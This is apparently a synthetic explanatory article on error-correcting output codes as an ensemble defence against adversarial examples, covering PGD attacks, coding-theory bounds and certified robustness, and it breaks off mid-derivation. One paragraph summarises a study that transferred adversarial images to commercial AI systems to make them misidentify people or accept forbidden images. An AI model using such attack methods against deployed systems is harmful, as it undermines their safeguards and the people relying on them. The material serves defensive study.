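# Error-correcting output codes as an ensemble defence against adversarial examples

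## What are adversarial examples and error-correcting output codes?

An error-correcting output code is a method for combining several classifiers into one. Each class has its own string of bits, and each neural network in an ensemble learns to predict one or a few of those bits. Given a new image, the ensemble produces a full string and chooses the class whose string is closest to it. Because the classes' strings differ from one another in many places, the ensemble can still choose the right class when a few bits are wrong. Engineers use the same principle to send messages over noisy channels.

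Since 2019, researchers have tried error-correcting output codes as a defence against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. Ordinary ensembles protect poorly against such changes because one altered image can fool most of their members at once. In a coded ensemble, the members divide the classes into groups in different ways, and researchers hope this makes it much harder to fool many of them with one small change.

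### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a wrong class of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they studied. In one set of altered photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every picture an ostrich.

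Papers in this field often use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, such as frogs and ships. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

An adversarial change is very different from random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person could hardly read the resulting digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

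Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has *n* pixels, the weights have an average magnitude of *m*, and the attacker moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε*mn*. For an MNIST digit and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196*m*, although each pixel has moved by only a quarter of its range. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so on average the changes cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

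### The attack budget

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and what they know. The attack budget, ε, limits the size of the change and depends on how one measures that size.

The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. The L2 measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, using the 0 to 1 scale. The two measures permit different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, far over the L2 budget. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1, but the change is more than thirty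 times the L-infinity budget. Comparing two robustness figures therefore requires checking the measure and budget used for each.

### How an attack works

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image, in these steps:

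1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, this gives the direction of change that makes the answer worse.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, α, in that direction.
4. Wherever a value now lies further than ε from the original, pull it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

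In symbols, where *L* is the loss, θ the weights, *y* the correct class and Π the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of full size ε from the original image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's standing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. Their conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative. Some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples,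 and PGD then fails to find them.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right when nobody attacks it, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues reported both for a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples made against it during training, a method called adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These results are all for the same network, so a measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit that a stronger attack may lower.

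Those figures are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the newest from 2024. The most robust model reaches 75.28% against AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, about six points below the 99.5% of the best undefended classifiers, so robustness still comes with a loss of clean accuracy. Any defence built on output codes needs to beat these results, or at least improve them when combined with an existing defence.

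An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient that PGD uses. A white-box attacker has the weights and full knowledge of how the defence works. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer, meaning that they fool the target too. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the adversarial images came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images, which is close to the network's accuracy on clean images.

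Black-box attacks can still do a lot of damage. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD against a group of public image models and submitted the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks meant to make a system misidentify a person or accept a forbidden image succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. Defence research nevertheless concentrates on white-box attackers, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge does not depend on secrecy.

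### Why one perturbation fools an ordinary ensemble

An ordinary ensemble averages the answers of several networks trained on the same task, which often differ only in the random numbers used in training. If each network made different mistakes, averaging should correct them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with twelve networks trained on MNIST. When they aimed FGSM at the whole ensemble with ε = 0.25, its error rate was 91.1%. When they aimed at just one member, the ensemble's error rate was still 87.9%. A single network of the same type had misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples at the same ε, so adding eleven more networks barely helped.

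Ensembles did worse in a more recent test on CIFAR-10. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) trained ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks, which had clean accuracies of 89.9% and 90.9%. FGSM at a budget of 0.031 reduced their accuracy to 49.1% and 45.3%, still well above the 20.2% of a single network, but 200 steps of PGD at the same budget reduced it to 0.5% and 0.4%.

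Under the linear account, a perturbation fools a network if it points broadly along that network's gradient and is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data, so their gradients share a direction. To check this, they took adversarial examples that both a deep network and a simple linear-type classifier got wrong, and found that the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

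This likeness has limits. Szegedy and colleagues built minimal adversarial examples on each of two small MNIST networks and tested them on the other. The error rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, well above the 0% that larger random noise produced but far below 100%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that plain PGD examples transfer only weakly between ordinarily trained networks, and more strongly between adversarially trained ones.

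More importantly in the white-box setting, the attacker does not have to rely on transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes the common ways of attacking several models together, which are to combine their outputs or their losses. If the attacker averages the losses, each PGD step follows the average of the members' gradients, so the attack searches directly for a change that works against all of them. The members need only share some vulnerable direction among the thousands available. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem with combinations of different weak defences, where an attacker who took the whole combination into account still succeeded with small changes.

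Networks that differ more from one another seem to share fewer weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) trained pools of MNIST classifiers and estimated the smallest number of altered versions of an image needed to fool every network at least once. A low number means that single altered images fool many networks. The pool that mixed architectures, data and training methods needed clearly more altered images than the pool whose networks differed only in their initial weights. But all these networks still learned to tell the same ten digits apart, whereas an output code changes the task itself.

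### Output codes

Take four of the CIFAR-10 classes and give each a string of seven bits:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| frog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table is the code matrix, and each row is the codeword of its class. Each column defines a binary task by dividing the four classes into two groups. Column 5 has a 1 for airplane and ship and a 0 for frog and horse, so the member that learns it has to separate vehicles from animals. Column 2 groups airplane with horse and ship with frog. This division doesn't match any everyday concept, but a network can still learn it from labelled pictures. The simplest arrangement has seven members, one per column, and none of them has to predict a class.

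The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The codewords for airplane and ship differ in the first four positions and agree in the last three, so their distance is 4. Every pair of codewords in this matrix is 4 apart, so the minimum distance is 4.

Suppose the ensemble receives a photograph of a frog. If every member is right, the output is the frog's codeword, 0011001. If the fifth member mistakes the frog for a vehicle, the output is 0011101, which is not the codeword of any class. Decoding compares this string with each class's codeword and picks the nearest. The string differs from airplane in 3 positions, from ship in 3, from frog in 1 and from horse in 5, so the answer is still frog. This code can correct any single wrong bit in the same way. This procedure is called hard decoding because it rounds each member's output to 0 or 1 before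 comparing. Soft decoding compares the unrounded values instead.

The usual output format of a neural network is also a code matrix, though a poor one. It has one output per class, so the four codewords would be 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. This one-hot code has a minimum distance of 2. If the only 1 in the frog's codeword turns into a 0, the resulting string, 0000, is equally far from all four codewords.

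### From accidental errors to deliberate ones

Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri proposed the method in 1991 and set it out at length in 1995, without attackers in mind. Many learning algorithms of the time worked best on yes-or-no questions, and the usual way to handle more classes was to train one yes-or-no function per class, which amounts to the one-hot code. Other researchers had already given each class its own string of bits, but they chose each column for its meaning, such as whether a digit contains a vertical line, so some classes differed in a single bit. Dietterich and Bakiri's *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* treats learning as a communication problem in which the correct class is the message, and the training examples, input features and learning algorithm together form the channel. Too few examples or a badly chosen feature corrupts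 some of the bits, and a code with well-separated codewords repairs them.

The codes were meant to improve ordinary accuracy, and they did. With decision trees, a code beat the direct multiclass method by a statistically significant margin on six of eight tasks and matched it on the other two. On NETtalk, where the task is to predict how each letter of an English word sounds, the code got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for the direct method and 68.6% for one function per class.

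Dietterich and Bakiri acknowledged that they could not fully explain this success. The members of their ensemble all learned from the same data with the same algorithm, so one would expect them to err on the same inputs, and no code can correct many errors at once. They suspected that the difference in tasks helped. The members of a standard ensemble all try to predict the same function, whereas each column of a code matrix defines a different one, which may make the members less likely to err on the same inputs.

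Output codes fell out of common use as deep networks grew more accurate with the one-hot code. The same two features, the spare bits and the variety of tasks, made them a possible defence against adversarial examples. Verma and Swami used them this way in 2019 in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, treating the attacker's perturbation as channel noise. They acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial perturbations, unlike the noise in coding theory, are not random.

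That difference is serious because an attack removes the reason to expect few wrong bits. That expectation depends on the members erring more or less independently, and a white-box attacker searches for inputs on which they err together. The code can still correct the same number of wrong bits, whatever caused them.

A code also doesn't make any one member harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest binary classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25. If the members of a coded ensemble are nearly as fragile when attacked individually, the ensemble's protection must come from the difficulty of fooling enough of them with the same change to the image.

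## How many members must an attacker fool?

The answer depends on the code matrix, and for the simplest coded ensemble it takes only counting to find it. In that ensemble each member predicts one bit and the decoding is hard, so all an attacker can do is turn right bits into wrong ones. Let *M* be the number of classes, *N* the number of bits and *d* the minimum distance of the code. The ensemble still chooses the right class as long as the number of wrong bits is at most

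$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

### The correction guarantee

Suppose the true class has codeword *c* and the members output a string *s* with *e* wrong bits, so that *s* is at distance *e* from *c*. Let *c′* be the codeword of any other class. Changing *c* into *s* and then *s* into *c′* takes at least as many bit flips as changing *c* into *c′* directly, and the direct route takes at least *d*. Therefore

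$$d \le e + \mathrm{dist}(s, c'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{dist}(s, c') \ge d - e.$$

If *e* is at most (*d* − 1)/2, then *d* − *e* is larger than *e*, so the output is closer to *c* than to *c′*. This holds for every wrong class, so decoding returns the right one. The proof does not depend on which bits are wrong or why, so it holds against an attacker too. Dietterich and Bakiri gave the example of a 15-bit code for the ten digits, which has a minimum distance of 7 and so corrects any three errors.

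With *d* = 8 the code also corrects three errors. Take two classes whose codewords are exactly 8 apart, and let the attacker flip some of the eight bits on which they differ:

| Wrong bits among the eight | Distance to the true codeword | Distance to the target codeword | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | true class |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | target class |

The outcome of a tie depends on the decoder, which might pick the first class in the list, pick at random or return no answer. Philippon and Gagné take the safer approach of counting a tie as a win for the attacker, so by their count an attacker must fool *t* + 1 members, which is four for their 16-bit code with *d* = 8. When *d* is odd, two codewords at the minimum distance cannot tie, and with *d* = 7 the fourth wrong bit can already change the class. Raising the minimum distance from 7 to 8 therefore turns some certain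 errors into ties but doesn't correct an extra error.

### Only some wrong bits help the attacker

Suppose the true codeword and a target codeword differ in *D* positions, and the attacker causes *a* errors in those positions and *b* errors elsewhere. The output is then *a* + *b* away from the true codeword and *D* − *a* + *b* away from the target. The *b* errors add equally to both distances, so the output is nearer to the target only if *a* is more than half of *D*. For a decoder that multiplies the members' probabilities, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, also find that only the columns in which two codewords differ affect the choice between them.

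The seven-bit code for airplane, ship, frog and horse corrects one wrong bit, but the effect of two wrong bits depends on which two they are. The frog's codeword differs from the airplane's in columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, from the ship's in columns 3, 4, 5 and 6, and from the horse's in columns 2, 3, 6 and 7. If the members for columns 5 and 6 are wrong about a photograph of a frog, the output is equally close to frog, airplane and ship. If the members for columns 1 and 3 are wrong, the output is 2 away from frog and 4 away from everything else, so the answer is still frog. Of the 21 possible pairs of wrong bits, 15 produce a tie and 6 leave the answer as frog. Random errors would sometimes land on a harmless pair, but an attacker who knows the code matrix can aim for a pair that produces a tie.

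Some target classes can also be much further away than the minimum distance. In Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code, the codewords for 0 and 1 differ in all 15 bits, so an attacker who wants a 0 read as a 1 must flip at least eight. The codewords for 0 and 2 differ in only 7 bits, so four well-chosen flips turn a 0 into a 2. The minimum distance is the right measure for an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, because that attacker can aim for the nearest class.

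The one-hot code has *d* = 2, so it cannot correct any errors. One wrong bit can force a tie, and a second can produce the codeword of another class. Ordinary networks choose the class with the largest output instead of rounding the outputs, but Verma and Swami point out that a big enough change to a single output may still cause an error.

### The Plotkin bound

Adding bits gives the codewords more room to differ, but there is a limit to how far apart they can all be. The Plotkin bound, a standard result in coding theory, states it as

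$$d \le \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{M-1} \right\rfloor.$$

The proof works by counting the pairs of classes that each column separates. A column that gives a 1 to *k* of the *M* classes and a 0 to the rest separates *k*(*M* − *k*) pairs, which is largest when the classes are split evenly. With ten classes, a column can separate at most 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 pairs. The average distance between two codewords is therefore at most 25/45 of the *N* bits, or 5*N*/9, and the smallest distance cannot exceed the average.

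For ten classes, the bound gives these limits:

| Bits | Largest *d* under the bound | Errors corrected at that *d* | *d* of a code in use | Errors it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 (one-hot) | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 32 | 17 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| 64 | 35 | 17 | 32 | 15 |

The last three rows show Philippon and Gagné's codes, with the minimum distance they required of each. These codes leave little room for improvement. Verma and Swami also reach a distance of 8 with 16 bits, using ten rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. Kumoi and colleagues describe a variant that meets the bound exactly. For suitable numbers of classes, deleting the one constant column of such a matrix leaves *M* − 1 bits and a distance of *M*/2.

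Since *d* is at most 5*N*/9, no code for ten classes, however long, can guarantee to correct more than 5/18 of its bits, about 28%. With many classes the limit falls towards a quarter. A plain majority vote can tolerate a larger share of errors. If sixteen ordinary networks all classify an image correctly, an attacker has to turn eight of them to the same wrong class to force a tie. With the best 16-bit code, an attacker can force a tie by fooling four members. The number of members an attacker must fool is therefore not a reason to prefer output codes to ordinary ensembles. A code gives better protection only if it is much harder to fool four members with different tasks than eight members with the same task, using one change to the image.

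### A bound from the members' radii

The correction guarantee also implies the bound below on the size of change that an ensemble can withstand. The bound does not assume that the members err independently.

For a given image, a member's radius is the size below which no change can make its bit wrong. A member whose bit is wrong on the unchanged image has radius 0. **Derivation 1:** if the code corrects *t* errors, the ensemble classifies the image correctly under every change smaller than the (*t* + 1)-th smallest of the *N* radii.

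A change smaller than the (*t* + 1)-th smallest radius can affect only members whose radii are below that value. There are at most *t* such members, so at most *t* bits are wrong, and the code corrects them.

Suppose the seven members in the frog example have these radii, in units of 1/255 under the L-infinity measure:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

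The code corrects one error, so the ensemble is safe below its members' second-smallest radius, 2/255. The weakest member alone would be safe only below 1/255.

Counting only the bits that help the attacker improves the bound. The airplane ties with the frog only if two of the members for columns 1, 2, 5 and 6 are wrong. Their radii are 1, 4, 6 and 3, so this takes a change of at least 3/255. The same calculation gives 3/255 for both the ship and the horse, so the ensemble is safe below 3/255. The bound improves because the two weakest members, those for columns 1 and 3, are one of the harmless pairs.

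Both versions of the bound allow for the worst case, in which a single change fools all the weakest members as soon as changes of that size can fool each one separately. If those members are vulnerable in different directions, the ensemble may withstand much larger changes, but knowing the radii is not enough to tell.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) uses a similar calculation for ensembles of decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. The members' votes have different weights. The method sorts their certified radii from largest to smallest and takes the first radius at which the members counted so far hold more than half the total weight. With sixteen equal votes, this is the eighth-smallest radius, whereas a 16-bit code with *d* = 8 gives the fourth-smallest, so the majority vote again has the advantage.

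### Finding a member's radius

An attack cannot establish a radius, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. A certified radius comes with a proof that no adversarial example lies within it. Either of the two common ways to get one would work for a member that predicts a single bit.

One way is to limit how fast the member's output can change. A function is *L*-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input. If the member outputs a real number *z* whose sign decides the bit, no input change smaller than |*z*|/*L* can flip the bit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, explains why this doesn't work for a network trained in the usual way. All feed-forward networks built from standard layers other than attention have some constant *L*, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Ordinary training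 also does nothing to move the decision boundary away from the images, so a better estimate of *L* would not be enough. The training has to keep *L* known and make the radii |*z*|/*L* large enough to be useful.

The other way is randomized smoothing. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the member on each and takes the majority answer. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the formula for a binary classifier. If the noise has standard deviation β and the member gives the majority answer on a share *s* of the noisy copies, the certified L2 radius is

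$$\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(s),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.25, a member that is right on 90% of noisy copies has a radius of 0.32. To reach the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, it must be right on about 97.7% of them. For a 16-bit code that corrects three errors, Derivation 1 then requires thirteen of the sixteen members to reach that level on the same image.

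### A bound from the members' average error

A radius applies to a single image, but one can also bound the ensemble's error over a whole dataset. Allwein, Schapire and Singer (2000), in *Reducing Multiclass to Binary*, proved that, with hard decoding, an ensemble's error on its training set is at most 2*N*/*d* times the average error of its members. Each wrong decision or tie needs at least *d*/2 wrong bits, so if the members make few mistakes in total, the ensemble can err on only a few images.

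The argument carries over to an attacker. Define a member's robust error as the share of images on which some change within the attack budget makes its bit wrong. The ensemble's robust error is the share on which some change within the budget makes it choose a wrong class or tie. **Derivation 2:**

$$\text{robust error of the ensemble} \;\le\; \frac{2N}{d} \times \text{average robust error of the members}.$$

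To see this, suppose an attacker fools the ensemble by changing an image. At least *d*/2 members are wrong on the changed image, so the original image counts towards each of those members' robust error. Summed over all members, the number of images on which each is vulnerable is therefore at least *d*/2 times the number on which the ensemble is vulnerable. Dividing by the total number of images gives the bound, which holds whether the members fail together or separately.

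For *N* = 16 and *d* = 8, the factor is 4, so if the members' robust error averages 10%, the ensemble's can be as high as 40%. A 10% average means that 1.6 members are vulnerable per image on average. The ensemble does worst when exactly four members are vulnerable on each of 40% of the images and a single change to the image fools all four. If no image has more than three vulnerable members, the ensemble never fails. If all sixteen members are vulnerable on the same 10% of images and on no others, it fails on at most 10%.

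The one-hot code has a factor of *M*, which is 10 for ten classes, so members with 10% robust error give no guarantee. Allwein and colleagues drew the same contrast for training error, where the bound is proportional to the number of classes with one member per class but doesn't depend on it for random codes. The Plotkin bound implies, however, that no code for ten classes has a factor below 3.6. When *d* is odd, rounding *d*/2 up makes the factor slightly lower than 2*N*/*d*, so Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code has a factor of 3.75 instead of 4.29.

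A longer code barely changes this factor, because *N* and *d* grow together. The 32-bit code with *d* = 16 has the same factor of 4 as the 16-bit code with *d* = 8. A long code is very valuable when the members' errors are independent, but an attack does not produce independent errors. Kumoi and colleagues model each member's estimate as the true one plus independent Gaussian noise. Under a condition on the class probabilities, they show that the ensemble's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most *M* − 1 times a quantity that shrinks exponentially as *d* grows.

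### Why fragile members make both bounds weak

Both bounds depend on the members' robustness, so they guarantee the ensemble almost none when the members have almost none. When every member can flip under a change of 1/255 or 2/255, the fourth-smallest radius is at most 2/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255. The bound on robust error becomes useless even sooner, because with a factor of 4 it reaches 100% once the members' average robust error is 25%.

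Networks trained without a defence are far beyond that point. Philippon and Gagné attacked a single ordinary network, built much like the members of their coded ensembles, at a budget of 0.031. The strongest version of PGD reduced its accuracy from 84.4% to 0.0%. That network chose among ten classes, and a member with a two-way task may be somewhat harder to fool. But it would have to be much harder, because Derivation 2 can guarantee the 75% robust accuracy of the best model on RobustBench only if the members of a 16-bit code have an average robust error of about 6% or less.

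Measured figures for the members wouldn't give a guarantee either, because a stronger attack may raise them. A guarantee needs certified figures for every member.

These weaknesses do not prove that a coded ensemble of fragile members must fail, because neither bound accounts for how hard it is to fool several members with one change to the input.

### Published guarantees for output codes

Certified robustness is well developed for single networks, and researchers have extended it to ordinary ensembles. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2021) studied ensembles because existing certified defences dealt with single models. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) is closer to the radius argument. It considers members that output both a class and a certified radius, and proves that if they meet a minimum standard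 of certified accuracy, some weighted combination of them classifies every training image correctly with a certified radius of the desired size. Neither result is about output codes, and there appears to be no published certificate for an output-code ensemble against a white-box attacker, although Derivation 1 would supply one for any ensemble whose members had certified radii.

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, proved a security guarantee for an output-code ensemble, but against a weaker attacker. They choose every bit of the code matrix at random and keep the matrix secret, like a cryptographic key. The attacker knows the training data and the training method but sees only the ensemble's predicted class. The ensemble rejects an input if its output is too far from every codeword, and a rejection counts as a failed attack.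 The attacker may submit one batch of images, all chosen in advance, and must then produce an adversarial example.

The proof turns an attack on the ensemble into an attack on a single random member. Consider a member that puts the true class and the target class on opposite sides and assigns all the other classes at random. Suppose that any change the attacker picks fails to flip such a member with probability at least *q*. Let *r* be the largest share of wrong bits at which the ensemble still answers. If *r* is less than *q*/2, the chance of a successful attack is below

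$$\exp\left(-2N\left(\frac{q}{2}-r\right)^2\right),$$

apart from a small chance that the answers to the attacker's images reveal something about the code. With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.05, for example, the limit is 73% for 16 members and less than 0.01% for 500. The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because the derivation bounds the chance of reaching one particular wrong class. Allowing for every wrong class would multiply it by nine on CIFAR-10.

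The argument depends on *q* being large enough, which Shi and colleagues assume without proving. To test this assumption, they trained 40 random members on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with images made on a separate, ordinary network. It held for most images and most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable when the target class was frog. They suggest that frogs look so different from the other nine classes that each member learns to detect them however the code groups the rest. If so, keeping the code secret gives little protection.

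Shi and colleagues also tried an attack that the proof doesn't cover, in which the attacker sent ten rounds of images and could base each round on the answers to the last. The ensemble held up well when it refused doubtful inputs readily. But the attack was mild, because it used FGSM on a small two-layer network trained to imitate the ensemble. Adversarial training can't easily strengthen the scheme either. Shi and colleagues note that it makes the members less accurate on ordinary images, so the ensemble would have to tolerate more wrong bits (a larger *r*) before refusing, which weakens the guarantee.

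Yu, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors*, proved another kind of guarantee, which covers random disturbances to the network's weights, such as those from hardware defects, while the input stays unchanged. They show that for very wide networks with very long codes, the disturbance almost never alters the decision if the codewords are far enough apart. They measure this separation as the straight-line distance divided by the square root of the code length. For codes of +1s and −1s, it equals twice the square root of *d*/*N*, so a longer code helps only if *d* grows faster than *N*, and the Plotkin bound limits how large *d*/*N* can get. The result does not carry over to adversarial examples, because it relies on independent random disturbances whose typical effect one can calculate in advance.

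## What happens when members fail together?

Suppose the codewords of two classes differ in eight bits, and an attack flips each of those bits with probability 0.3. The wrong class wins outright if five or more flip. If the flips are independent, the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{8-k} \approx 5.8\%.$$

If the members' errors are perfectly correlated, all eight bits flip or none do, so the probability is 30% and eight members do no better than one.

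Correlation can also arise without any link between the members, because some images are harder than others. Suppose each bit flips with probability 0.9 on a quarter of the images and 0.1 on the rest. The average flip probability is still 0.3, and the members still fail independently on any one image.

| Bits that differ | Independent | Hard and easy images | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
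| 8 | 5.8% | 24.9% | 30% |
| 16 | 2.6% | 25.0% | 30% |
| 32 | 0.5% | 25.0% | 30% |

A longer code helps only in the first column.

Some error patterns are worse than perfect correlation. With eight bits and a flip rate of 0.3, an attack produces an average of 2.4 wrong bits per image. An attacker who could choose where those errors fell would flip exactly five bits on 48% of the images and none on the rest.

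### Independent noise

Kumoi and colleagues analyse how well a code performs when the members' errors are random. A perfect member would output the probability *p* that the image belongs to a class in its 1-group. To model a real member's output, they convert *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independently for each member. For each class, the decoder multiplies the probabilities that the members assign to that class's bits, then picks the class with the largest product. The excess error is the ensemble's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class.

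In a contest between two classes whose codewords are *d* apart, the evidence for the right class grows roughly in proportion to *d*, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is σ√*d*. The evidence therefore outgrows the noise, and the chance that noise reverses the decision falls exponentially with *d*. Let λ be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes. For a code that contains every way of separating *n* of the *M* classes from the rest, the excess error is at most

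$$(M-1)\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma^2}\ln^2\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

There is also a lower bound, which holds for every code. If θ₂ is the probability of the second likeliest class, *d*₁₂ the distance between the codewords of the two likeliest, and *Q*(*x*) the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*, the excess error is at least

$$\lambda\,Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{d_{12}}}{\sigma}\ln\frac{1-\theta_2}{\theta_2}\right).$$

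If two likely classes have close codewords, extra columns that don't separate them cannot remove the error. All the theorems are machine-checked in the proof assistant Lean 4.

In a simulation with σ = 1 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 for the two most likely classes, the ensemble missed the most likely class 7.3% of the time at *d* = 8, 1.7% at *d* = 16 and 0.06% at *d* = 36. The number of classes rose from 6 to 20 over the same range, which should have made the task harder.

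The bounds separate the common codes clearly:

| Code | Bits | Minimum distance | Both for 16 classes | Excess error as *M* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest binary | log₂ *M*, rounded up | 1 | 4 and 1 | need not vanish |
| One-versus-rest (one-hot) | *M* | 2 | 16 and 2 | never vanishes |
| Two-versus-rest | *M*(*M* − 1)/2 | 2(*M* − 2) | 120 and 28 | falls exponentially in *M* |
| Hadamard | *M* − 1 | *M*/2 | 15 and 8 | falls exponentially in *M*, under a condition |
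| Exhaustive | 2^(*M*−1) − 1 | 2^(*M*−2) | 32,767 and 16,384 | falls exponentially in 2^*M* |

The exhaustive code uses every possible division of the classes, which is impractical for more than a dozen or so classes. Of the codes in the table, only the Hadamard code gets an exponent of order *M* from fewer than *M* bits. Its condition holds when the probability outside the two most likely classes is spread evenly over the remaining classes, and can fail when a few of them have most of it.

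### Shared noise and the effective distance

Members that learn from the same images are unlikely to have independent noise. Kumoi and colleagues extend the bounds to correlated Gaussian noise by replacing *d*/σ² with an effective distance,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{d^2}{V},$$

where *V* is the variance of the summed noise in the contest between the two classes. Independent noise has *V* = *d*σ², which gives back *d*/σ². Any correlation that makes the errors add up raises *V* and shrinks the effective distance.

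The effect depends on what the members share. Suppose first that a disturbance shifts every member's log-odds by the same amount. Each class's score then changes in proportion to the number of 1s in its codeword, so the shift does not affect the choice of class if all codewords contain the same number of 1s. In the seven-bit code for four classes, the codewords for ship, frog and horse each contain three 1s, so a common shift cannot affect the choice between them. The codeword for airplane contains seven, so the same shift would raise or lower its score relative to the other three.

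Noise attached to a class is much more harmful. If a photograph of a frog happens to look a little like a horse, every member with horse in its 1-group leans towards 1. More columns repeat this mistake instead of averaging it out. Let σ₀² be the variance of each member's private noise and σ_c² the variance of the noise attached to each class. For a code whose codewords are all equally far apart and contain equally many 1s,

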